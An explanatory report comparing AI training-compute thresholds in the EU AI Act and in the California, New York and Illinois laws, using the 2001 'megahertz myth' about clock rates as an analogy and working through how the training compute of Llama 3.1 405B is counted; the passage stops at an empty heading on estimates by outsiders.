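# Are training-compute thresholds comparable across AI architectures, number formats and ways of adding up?

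## What is a training-compute threshold, and why compare it with clock rate?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which an AI model, or the company that trains it, falls under a rule. Lawmakers use such thresholds to single out the largest models for extra duties, such as safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities". California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, in the act that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

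Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider, such as the firm that rents out the chips, can check it. Tests of a model's abilities can't be run until the model exists. But training compute may not be comparable between runs that differ in model design, number format or chips, because an operation in one run may contribute more to the model's abilities than an operation in the other. Computer buyers had a similar problem around 2000 with processor clock rate, which was precise but a poor guide to the relative speed of different kinds of machines. Some people later made the comparisons even less reliable by adding clock rates together.

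### Operations, totals and speeds

An AI model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculation, called an architecture. Training sets the parameters. To train a model on text, developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer multiplies numbers that represent the tokens by the parameters and adds up the results to predict the next token. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates which way to move each parameter to improve the prediction, and moves each one slightly. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

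Each multiplication or addition during training is an operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the term "training compute" for the total number of operations over the whole process. A model with more parameters needs more operations for each token, and training on more text takes more rounds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, add that the kind of data, the architecture and the training method also affect the total, sometimes by a lot.

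Most of the numbers involved are floating-point numbers, which computers store much like scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, as in 6.02 × 10^23. One operation on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The number of bits used for each number is its precision. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns and four bits only 16, so 4-bit arithmetic is much coarser, but chips designed for it run it faster than 16-bit arithmetic. A multiplication counts as one FLOP at either precision, and the legal definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* sets no minimum number of bits.

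Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Chipmakers advertise the speed of these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A speed in FLOP/s differs from a total in FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at its peak rate would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach the European threshold, and ten thousand would need about a year to reach the Californian one. Real runs take longer because chips sit idle part of the time, until data or results from other chips arrive.

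### The megahertz myth

A processor is timed by an internal clock, and its clock rate is the number of ticks per second. One megahertz (MHz) is a million ticks per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pushing the Limit* (2001), older chips performed a single operation per tick, so clock rate was a reasonable guide to speed. Advertisements still quoted clock rate in 2001, although by then the amount of work per tick varied with the chip and the software, and fast processors often had to wait for slower memory.

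Apple had a commercial reason to object to judging chips by clock rate, since its Macintosh computers used the PowerPC G4, which had a lower clock rate than Intel's Pentium 4. On 18 July 2001 its chief executive, Steve Jobs, gave the same task on stage to an 867 MHz G4 and a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. The G4 finished in 45 seconds and the Pentium in 82. Jobs used the term "megahertz myth" for the belief that the chip with the higher clock rate should have won.

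The G4's advantage is larger per tick than in seconds. In 45 seconds the G4 ticked about 39 billion times (867 million × 45). In 82 seconds the Pentium ticked about 139 billion times (1.7 billion × 82). Both did the same job, so the G4 did about 3.6 times as much work per tick.

Much of the explanation is the pipeline, the series of stages through which a chip passes each instruction, like an assembly line. Low End Mac, a website for Macintosh users, reported in its notes on the keynote that the G4's pipeline had seven stages and the Pentium 4's had 20. If each stage does less, the clock can run faster. But when the chip wrongly guesses which way a program will branch, it has to discard the half-finished instructions and refill the pipeline, which takes more clock ticks when the pipeline is longer. MicroDesign Resources (2000) noted this tradeoff in its analysis of the Pentium 4 design and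 pointed out two stages that only moved signals across the chip.

The figure of 3.6 comes from a single task that Apple chose. In a demonstration six months earlier, recorded in the University of Utah's *Keynote Address*, a 733 MHz G4 finished a set of image edits in 24 seconds and a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 took 36, so the G4 did about 3.1 times as much work per clock tick. In July Apple also showed a video task that the G4 completed more than twice as fast as a Pentium 4, which makes the ratio for that task at least 3.9.

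The blog post USS Clueless' *Megahertz Myth* (2002) also criticized the testing, objecting that Apple had never disclosed which image filters it ran in January 2001 or how much memory the PC had. According to the post, the PC edition of the program, Photoshop 6.0, had shipped with leftover debugging code that typically made filters three times slower. The post also described an independent graphics test in which a Mac with two 1 GHz G4s lost every round to both a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 and a PC with two 1.67 GHz Athlons from Intel's rival AMD.

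Apple's ratios therefore probably overstate the G4's performance, but evidence from other chips also counts against clock rate as a measure of performance. *Clock Speed Is Not Output* (Coffee, 2001) cites tests in which a 1 GHz Athlon beat a 1.4 GHz Pentium 4. AMD even sold a 1.53 GHz chip as the "1800+", on the ground that it outperformed competitors' 1.8 GHz chips.

### Adding clock rates together

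When makers began putting two or more processors, called cores, on one chip, they created a new way to misstate a chip's speed, which is to multiply its clock rate by the number of cores. This "cumulative clock rate" turns a dual-core 2.8 GHz chip into a 5.6 GHz chip, although each core still runs at 2.8 GHz. The second core can work at the same time as the first, but that helps only if the job can be divided between them.

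Suppose 40% of a program's running time goes to steps that each need the result of the step before, so they must run on one core. If the other 60% splits evenly between two 2.8 GHz cores, the program takes 40% + 30% = 70% of the time it would take on one core. A single core of the same design would have to run at 4 GHz to match that. The sum of 5.6 GHz is an upper limit, which the chip reaches only if the work divides perfectly and the cores never slow each other down.

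In MIT Technology Review's *Watching the Clock* (2002), Sun Microsystems executive David Yen said that clock rate had become misleading because several processors on one chip can compete for memory. IBM's Ravi Arimilli disagreed, saying that clock rate was still a legitimate measure on a chip with wide enough connections to memory. On both views, the usefulness of clock rate depends on the chip's access to memory, which clock rate does not measure.

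Apple's advertising from July 2001 suggests that the sum of two processors' clock rates can be a poor guide to their speed. Apple (2001) promoted a model with two 800 MHz processors, which add up to 1,600 MHz, as up to 83% faster than a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 at common Photoshop operations. On stage that day, a single 867 MHz chip had beaten the same Pentium by 82%. The tests may have differed, so these figures can't support an exact ratio, but the extra 733 MHz made almost no difference to the reported advantage.

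Adding the clock rates of different processors introduces a separate error, because a clock cycle can do different amounts of work on each. The clock rates of the 867 MHz G4 and the 1.7 GHz Pentium sum to 2,567 MHz. On Jobs's task, however, the Pentium performed like a G4 at about 476 MHz, so the pair was equivalent to 1,343 MHz of G4 at best.

### How far the comparison carries

Coffee likened clock rate to a car's tachometer, which shows how fast the engine turns, and told buyers to watch the speedometer. A FLOP total is closer to the odometer, because each FLOP in an accurate count is a piece of arithmetic that some chip carried out, whereas a clock ticks whether or not the chip gets anything done. That is an advantage over clock rate, but the total doesn't measure how useful the arithmetic was. A developer can use 10^25 operations on a poor design or badly chosen text and end up with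 a weak model.

Clock rate is also a speed, while training compute is an amount. Adding the speeds of two cores predicts work that they may never do, whereas adding the operations that two accelerators have already performed gives a sound total as long as the operations are alike. In AI, an accelerator's peak rate is more like clock rate, and adding peak rates has the same problem as adding clock rates. In January 2002, Apple (2002) advertised its Mac with two 1 GHz G4s as capable of 15 billion floating-point operations per second. That configuration lost every round of the graphics test six months later, and *USS Clueless* blamed memory too slow to keep even one of the processors supplied.

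Training compute and clock rate are most alike in how they depend on design. Among chips of the same design, a higher clock rate means a faster chip. Heim and Koessler similarly claim that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, the amount of compute is directly related to what an AI model can do. When designs differ, neither figure alone is enough to determine which chip is faster or which model is more capable.

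Both figures can also change the behaviour of the people whose products they measure. According to Museums Victoria's history of the episode, Intel sacrificed performance per clock cycle to reach higher clock rates, because buyers believed in them. A legal threshold instead gives developers a reason to keep the figure low. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that developers may stop training just below the threshold, or favour architectures that need fewer operations, solely to avoid regulation.

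An error of the same size matters less for compute thresholds than for clock rates. A shopper in 2001 was choosing between machines whose clock rates differed by a factor of two, so an error of a factor of 3.6 made the comparison worthless. Thresholds sort models across several powers of ten, and a factor of 3.6 is only a little more than half of one. It is also less than a year's growth, since Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute increases about fourfold a year. They conclude that the exact method of counting is not critical. That is reasonable for models far from a threshold, but for a model within a factor of four of it, the method can determine whether the law applies.

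### Three senses of "meaningful"

People who call a compute figure meaningful or meaningless may mean any of three properties, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

A figure is repeatable if two people who measure the same thing get the same number. Clock rate is highly repeatable, since anyone with the right instrument will find that an 867 MHz chip ticks 867 million times a second. Operations are harder to count. Printing Impressions, a trade magazine, reported that the first G4s performed four floating-point operations per tick, which would give two 1 GHz processors 8 billion a second, but Apple advertised 15 billion. The likeliest explanation is that the chip could multiply and add in a single step, which some people count as one operation and others as two. For AI training, Heim and Koessler found no standardised method of measurement. Erben, Negele and colleagues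 (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two approaches, one starting from the hardware and the other from the model's parameters, and also see a need for standard methods.

Comparability is a stricter requirement because the number must measure the same thing in different runs. Clock rate fails it even when measured exactly, as the factor of 3.6 shows. For training compute, the question is whether a 4-bit operation should be counted in the same sum as a 16-bit one, and whether an operation does the same job in a model that uses all its parameters for every token as in a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of them. Two engineers could agree exactly on two totals without settling either question.

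Lawmakers care most about whether the figure tracks a model's ability or risk. For some years it did so fairly well. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, a model's initial large training run on text once made up 90–99% of its training compute, and more compute consistently brought stronger models. Epoch AI thinks this link has been breaking down as developers rely more on other techniques, such as training a model on text written by another model.

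On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The total includes the later stages of training, according to a forum post by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A reply to the post pointed out that the strongest Claude models could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models. Even so, some models at the frontier fell below California's threshold. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. A lower threshold would bring more of them under the law, but it would not make the number of operations a better indicator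 of ability.

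## What do the laws tell developers to count?

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations means little until lawmakers define which operations count. The EU's AI Act and the newer acts in California, New York and Illinois each address this in a few lines. They leave some questions unanswered, and the answers could change a total by half, or in one unusual case by a factor of thousands.

### The American wording

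The American wording comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integers are whole numbers, which chips store without an exponent. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general threshold. The order left unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, counted towards the total. It also set a separate limit for clusters of chips. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

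California's legislature had used the same phrase in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill covered a newly trained model only if the training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. A cost test partly corrects for number format, because coarser arithmetic is cheaper. An A100 chip running at half its peak rate would need about 178 million hours for 10^26 FLOP, so the run would pass $100 million if each chip-hour cost more than 56 cents. In a format that doubled the chip's speed, the run would take half as many hours and pass $100 million only if each cost more than $1.12.

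SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, has no cost test. Under its definitions, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success) or other "material modifications". A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

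The New York State Senate's original bill text set the threshold at 10^26 "computational operations", gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples, and included a cost test of $100 million. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the amended law, known as the RAISE Act, follows California's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted the same threshold in an act that its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

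These laws apply to few models so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that a handful of models exceed 10^26, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### The European wording

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets a threshold for the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training, measured in floating-point operations. According to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this total includes computation used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as the first large training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

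The European Commission explains how it interprets the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also include a lower figure that is not in the Act. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

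| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence data |
| Kinds of operation | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Weighting by precision | None; the guidelines count all operations equally | None | None |
| Sparsity | No rule | No rule | No rule |
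| Stages that count | Activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | Original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Unclear for fine-tuning |
| Method of calculation | None in the Act; the guidelines accept any method accurate to within 30% | None | None |
| Effect of exceeding the threshold | A presumption that the developer can contest | The model is a "frontier model", with no procedure for contesting it | Duty to report to the federal government |

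### What is one operation?

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Engineers don't normally count assignments, which store a value in memory. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, they usually count two operations. If storing the new total is an assignment, the legal count is three, and a run that engineers would put at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the European threshold. The European Commission doesn't seem to intend this, since the formula its guidelines suggest for language models covers only multiplications and additions.

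The American acts don't define an operation. A developer whose chips multiply and add in a single step could therefore count each step as one operation and get half the usual total. The same ambiguity probably explains Apple's figure for the G4. The lower total would be hard to defend in court, though, because the convention of counting two operations per step is so well established.

None of the laws gives more weight to higher-precision arithmetic. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision.

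The definitions also have no rule on sparsity, which lets a chip skip some arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero or the model leaves some of its parameters unused. Under the ordinary meaning of the words, a multiplication that no chip performed is not an operation and doesn't count. But chipmakers sometimes advertise peak rates that include skipped multiplications, and a developer who starts from such a rate without correcting for them can report twice the true total.

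The laws also don't prescribe a way of calculating the total. The Commission's guidelines accept any method that, in the developer's best judgement, comes within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 53* lets the Commission set methods of measurement and calculation, so it could narrow this margin. Formal technical standards are further off, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

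### Do integer operations count?

California, New York and Illinois count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The natural reading of "integer or floating-point operations" is that developers add the two kinds together, so a run with 6 × 10^25 of each exceeds 10^26. The phrase may be too broad, because it doesn't exclude the integer operations computers use to keep track of memory addresses and count steps, although these are probably a small share of the work in a large training run.

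In the EU, it is uncertain whether integer operations count. Read literally, Article 3 leaves out the multiplication of two integers, because it involves no floating-point number. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8-bit integers. To produce one output, the chip might multiply 4,096 pairs of integers, add up the products, and multiply the sum by a floating-point factor that restores its scale. That is about 8,192 integer operations for each floating-point operation. If the whole run worked this way, 10^26 operations would include only about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the European threshold of 10^25. Some steps of a real run would still use floating-point numbers, so the legal total would be higher, but it could easily stay below the threshold.

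There are good arguments against the literal reading. Article 3 describes floating-point numbers as a subset of the real numbers, "typically" stored as an integer scaled by an exponent. The number 7 belongs to that subset, since it equals 7 × 2^0, and it is the same number when a chip stores it as a plain integer. Article 51 sets the threshold on "computation" and uses the floating-point operation only as the unit of measurement. The purpose of the threshold also favours counting integer operations, because training with integers doesn't make a model less capable. A court would probably accept these arguments, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by adding "integer or", which the American order already contained.

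For now, the uncertainty matters more for synthetic data than for training itself. As far as is publicly known, developers train the largest models mainly with floating-point numbers, but they often run finished models with integers to save money. If a model running on 8-bit integers generates training text, a developer who reads Article 3 literally could leave out most of the compute used to generate it.

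California's definition leaves a different gap because it doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run, 1.5 × 10^25 on generating text for it and 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The European total is 1.05 × 10^26 if the text generation counts in full. The Californian total is the same if generating the text is part of "computing for the original training run". Otherwise it is 9 × 10^25, which is too low for the model to count as a frontier model.

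### What happens above the threshold

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the first large run begins, and to report it to two significant figures.

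The Commission then presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Under *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

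A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. For comparing different kinds of training runs, the most relevant argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute total. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The guidelines ask for actual or forecast test results, and recommend adding details of the architecture, number of parameters and training data.

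The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission looks at how far the total exceeds 10^25, so a developer whose total is ten times the threshold has a harder case to make than one just above it. Safety measures don't help a developer avoid the classification, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

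This procedure helps only when the count overstates what a model can do. A model below 10^25 can be highly capable because its design makes better use of each operation, and its developer has no reason to volunteer it for regulation. The Act lets the Commission designate such a model as posing systemic risk whatever its total. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can start this process itself or act on an alert from a panel of scientists, but either way someone first has to notice the model. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

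The American acts have neither of these corrections. They classify a foundation model as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, and not otherwise, regardless of how capable it is. The exact count therefore matters more than in Europe, because the developer can't offer other evidence about the model.

The consequences are lighter, though, and are mostly disclosure requirements. In Illinois, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to Clark Hill. Large frontier developers have most of the demanding duties. From 2028 these include a yearly independent audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. So a start-up with little revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations without having to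 be audited.

### Who can change the definitions

The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new law, through a "delegated act" that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

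These reasons can support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, which argues for a lower threshold. But they also help make the most advanced models more capable, and if those models use far more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold also covers models that are much less capable, which argues for a higher one.

The second problem has had more attention in Europe. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's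 priorities for the year. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the threshold in the European Commission's text of Article 51 was still 10^25 on 23 November.

California's legislature kept the power to change its threshold but ordered a yearly review. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider comparable thresholds elsewhere, adopt a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the act, and take account of comments from academics, companies and others. It collected comments for its first review until June 2026.

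Three further criteria concern the measure itself. A developer should be able to tell as early as possible, preferably before training, whether the law will apply. Working this out should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to verify the answer.

A FLOP total does fairly well on all three, although a long period of reinforcement learning may add unplanned operations. A total weighted by precision would be harder to calculate and verify, because an outsider would also need to know which number formats the developer used at each step.

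Processor clock rate would meet these three criteria even better, but none of them concerns whether the measure tracks ability. That requirement comes from another part of the section, under which the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the present definition falls short of that aim. The legislature also acknowledges in its findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

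## How is the total for one training run worked out?

Developers usually estimate the total from a few figures they already have, rather than logging every operation. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act describe two ways to do this. With the architecture method, developers calculate how many operations the model's mathematics requires. With the hardware method, they calculate how much arithmetic the chips did from how long and how fast they ran.

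Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test case because Meta published nearly everything that both methods need. It is also a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token.

### The architecture method

Suppose a single parameter has the value 0.5. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip performs two operations with that parameter. It multiplies the parameter by an incoming number, say 2, and adds the product to a running sum.

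In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model from the prediction error to calculate how each parameter contributed to it. Suppose the error signal reaching this parameter is 0.1. The chip multiplies the signal by the earlier input (0.1 × 2) to find which way to move the parameter, and by the parameter itself (0.1 × 0.5) to find the signal for the layer before. It adds each product to a running sum, so the backward pass takes four operations for this parameter.

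Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total for a run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission's guidelines suggest this rule for large dense language models and cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used it to compare models of very different sizes.

According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same total, presumably because it used the same rule.

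The token count includes repeated passes over the same data. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission counts this as 10 trillion tokens and gets about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule leaves out several kinds of arithmetic, most of them tiny. For example, the step that updates the parameters takes several operations per parameter, but for most of the Llama run it happened only once per 16 million tokens.

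Attention is the omission that can matter to the total. Here the model compares each token with earlier tokens in the same stretch of text, known as the context. The comparisons multiply numbers that represent tokens by each other, not by parameters, so a count based on parameters misses them. Each token needs more comparisons as the context gets longer.

Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for the size of the omission. Relative to the work that the rule does count, attention adds about

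context length ÷ (12 × width),

where the width is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and did most of its training on contexts of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds about 4%. At the end of the run Meta lengthened the context in stages to about 131,000 tokens, at which attention adds 67%. That part of the training covered only about 800 billion tokens. Even if all of them had been at the full length, the extra attention would have added no more than about 3% to the total for the run.

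Nvidia publishes a fuller count for the same model, for use in speed tests: 2.17 × 10^16 operations per 8,192 tokens, or 9% more than the rule gives. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, for which Nvidia counts twice as many operations as Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives. This is probably because Nvidia counts comparisons between all pairs of tokens in the context, although each token needs to be compared only with those before it. Nvidia also assumes 16 groups in one part of the attention mechanism where Meta's paper lists eight, which adds about 1%. The architecture method can therefore give totals from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 operations, even for a model whose design is public.

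The Commission tells developers to use the rule only when attention is negligible, but its test for this seems to contain a mistake. It compares the context length with twelve times the number of parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues use twelve times the model's width. In Llama 3.1 405B, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at a context of about 197,000 tokens. The Commission's wording would allow the rule until the context approached five trillion tokens, so the test excludes practically no models.

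### The hardware method

The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak rate and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a training run achieves, and it is always well below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting.

Meta's model card, the data sheet that accompanies the model, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model. The H100's peak rate is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format that Meta used, and higher in coarser formats. At the 16-bit peak rate, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reports utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% with the longest contexts. The hardware method therefore gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 10–25% more than the simple rule.

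Meta's utilisation figures don't come from a counter inside the chips, so they don't show that the chips did 10–25% more arithmetic than the model needed. According to Nvidia's instructions, engineers normally calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed by the operations the model needs per token, then dividing by the time, the number of chips and the peak rate. The hardware method multiplies by the same three quantities, which cancels the division. With a utilisation figure of this kind, it is therefore the same calculation as the architecture method, and the two can disagree only if they use different hours or a different number of operations per token.

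Both probably happened here. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time was effective training time, so up to a tenth of the GPU-hours may have gone on stops and restarts. If a full tenth did, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the remaining hours implies utilisation of 38%, the bottom of Meta's range, which Meta reached only with the longest contexts. If Meta's engineers also counted attention as Nvidia does, utilisation was 42%, in the upper part of the range. The GPU-hours may also include some post-training, since the model card doesn't break them down by stage.

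Utilisation varies so much between runs that a developer has to measure it. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, used the hardware method to work out which AI Act duties applied to a small model from the Italian company Engineering Group. The main run took 235,000 hours on A100 chips at an average utilisation of 21%. Training on long texts ran at 14% and a later stage at 8%. Post-training stayed well below 10% because it includes generating text. The model does this one token at a time, with frequent pauses while chips exchange results. The total came to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

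The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. That would have put the Italian total at 1.4 × 10^23, above the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. Because the figures for post-training are low, chip-hours also become a poorer guide as developers spend more of them on reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text.

### Operations needed and operations executed

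So far the count has covered only operations that the model's mathematics requires. Chips often perform more, mainly because they run short of memory.

In the example above, the backward pass needed the number 2 from the forward pass. A large model produces so many of these intermediate results, called activations, that storing them all can take more memory than the chips have. Developers can discard most of them and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Doing this for the whole model means running the forward pass twice, as *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) explains. Each parameter then takes eight operations per token (two for each forward pass and four for the backward pass), a third more than the six needed without recomputation. *MeCeFO* (2025), a paper on keeping training going when chips fail, reports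 the same one-third overhead for the modules it recomputes.

Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations needed to train the model, while hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts everything the chips execute, including recomputation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) compared full and selective recomputation on a model with 530 billion parameters, using 2,240 A100s. With full recomputation, MFU was 42.1% and HFU about 56%. Recomputing only the activations that take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute raised MFU to 54.2%. The chips executed operations at about the same rate in both runs, but nearly all the operations in the second were needed to train the model, so training went 29% faster.

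Recomputation doesn't explain the gap in the Llama figures, because Meta didn't use it on contexts of 8,192 tokens and because Meta reports utilisation as MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), which doesn't count recomputed operations.

Failures also add operations. The Llama run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Maintenance and other planned changes caused 47 of the stops, and faulty hardware caused most of the others. A single broken GPU could force the whole job to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Meta saved copies often to limit the loss. Since all interruptions took less than a tenth of the time, the repeated work was at most a few per cent of the total.

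A developer may also abandon a whole run and start again with different settings. The failed run can use as much arithmetic as a successful one, but its only contribution to the finished model is what the engineers learned from it.

### What the rules say to leave out

The Commission's guidelines exclude recomputation to save memory. They also exclude exploratory work that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, which would cover most failed runs. They don't mention work repeated after a restart, but the same reasoning suggests leaving it out, because the discarded updates contributed nothing to the final model.

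A developer in Europe who uses the hardware method should therefore enter MFU. The guidelines' term is only "GPU utilisation", which a developer could take to mean HFU, and that would overstate the compute of a run with full recomputation by a third. Monitoring software often uses the same term for the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which can be close to 100% in a run with an MFU of 40%.

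The American acts contain no such exclusions. A chip that recalculates an activation performs the operations again, so a cautious developer in California might count them. With full recomputation, a run that needs 8 × 10^25 operations executes about 1.07 × 10^26 and so exceeds the threshold.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gives much the same advice as the Commission. It recommends leaving out recomputation and discarded versions of a model, and counting all operations equally, whether integer or floating-point and at any precision. The Forum's members have an interest in low totals, and both exclusions lower them. But there is a good argument for leaving out recomputation, because it produces the same numbers a second time and so doesn't improve the finished model.

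The Forum considers both methods valid, the architecture method as the more precise and the hardware method as useful for a first assessment. But it describes the hardware method as multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak rate, without mentioning utilisation. Taken literally, that would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly three times the architecture figure and enough to pass the American threshold. The calculation gives only an upper limit, which is probably all the Forum intended.

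The Forum accepts approximations if together they change the total by less than 5%. Leaving attention out of the Llama count changes the total by 4% with Kaplan and colleagues' formula and by about 8% with Nvidia's, so it is acceptable only with the first formula.

The Commission allows a much wider margin of 30% because it considers precise estimates difficult, for instance before training is complete. It expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 405B, a reported figure of 3.8 × 10^25 would be acceptable even if the true figure were as high as 4.9 × 10^25, so the margin covers every result that either method gave above.

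### Estimates by outsiders

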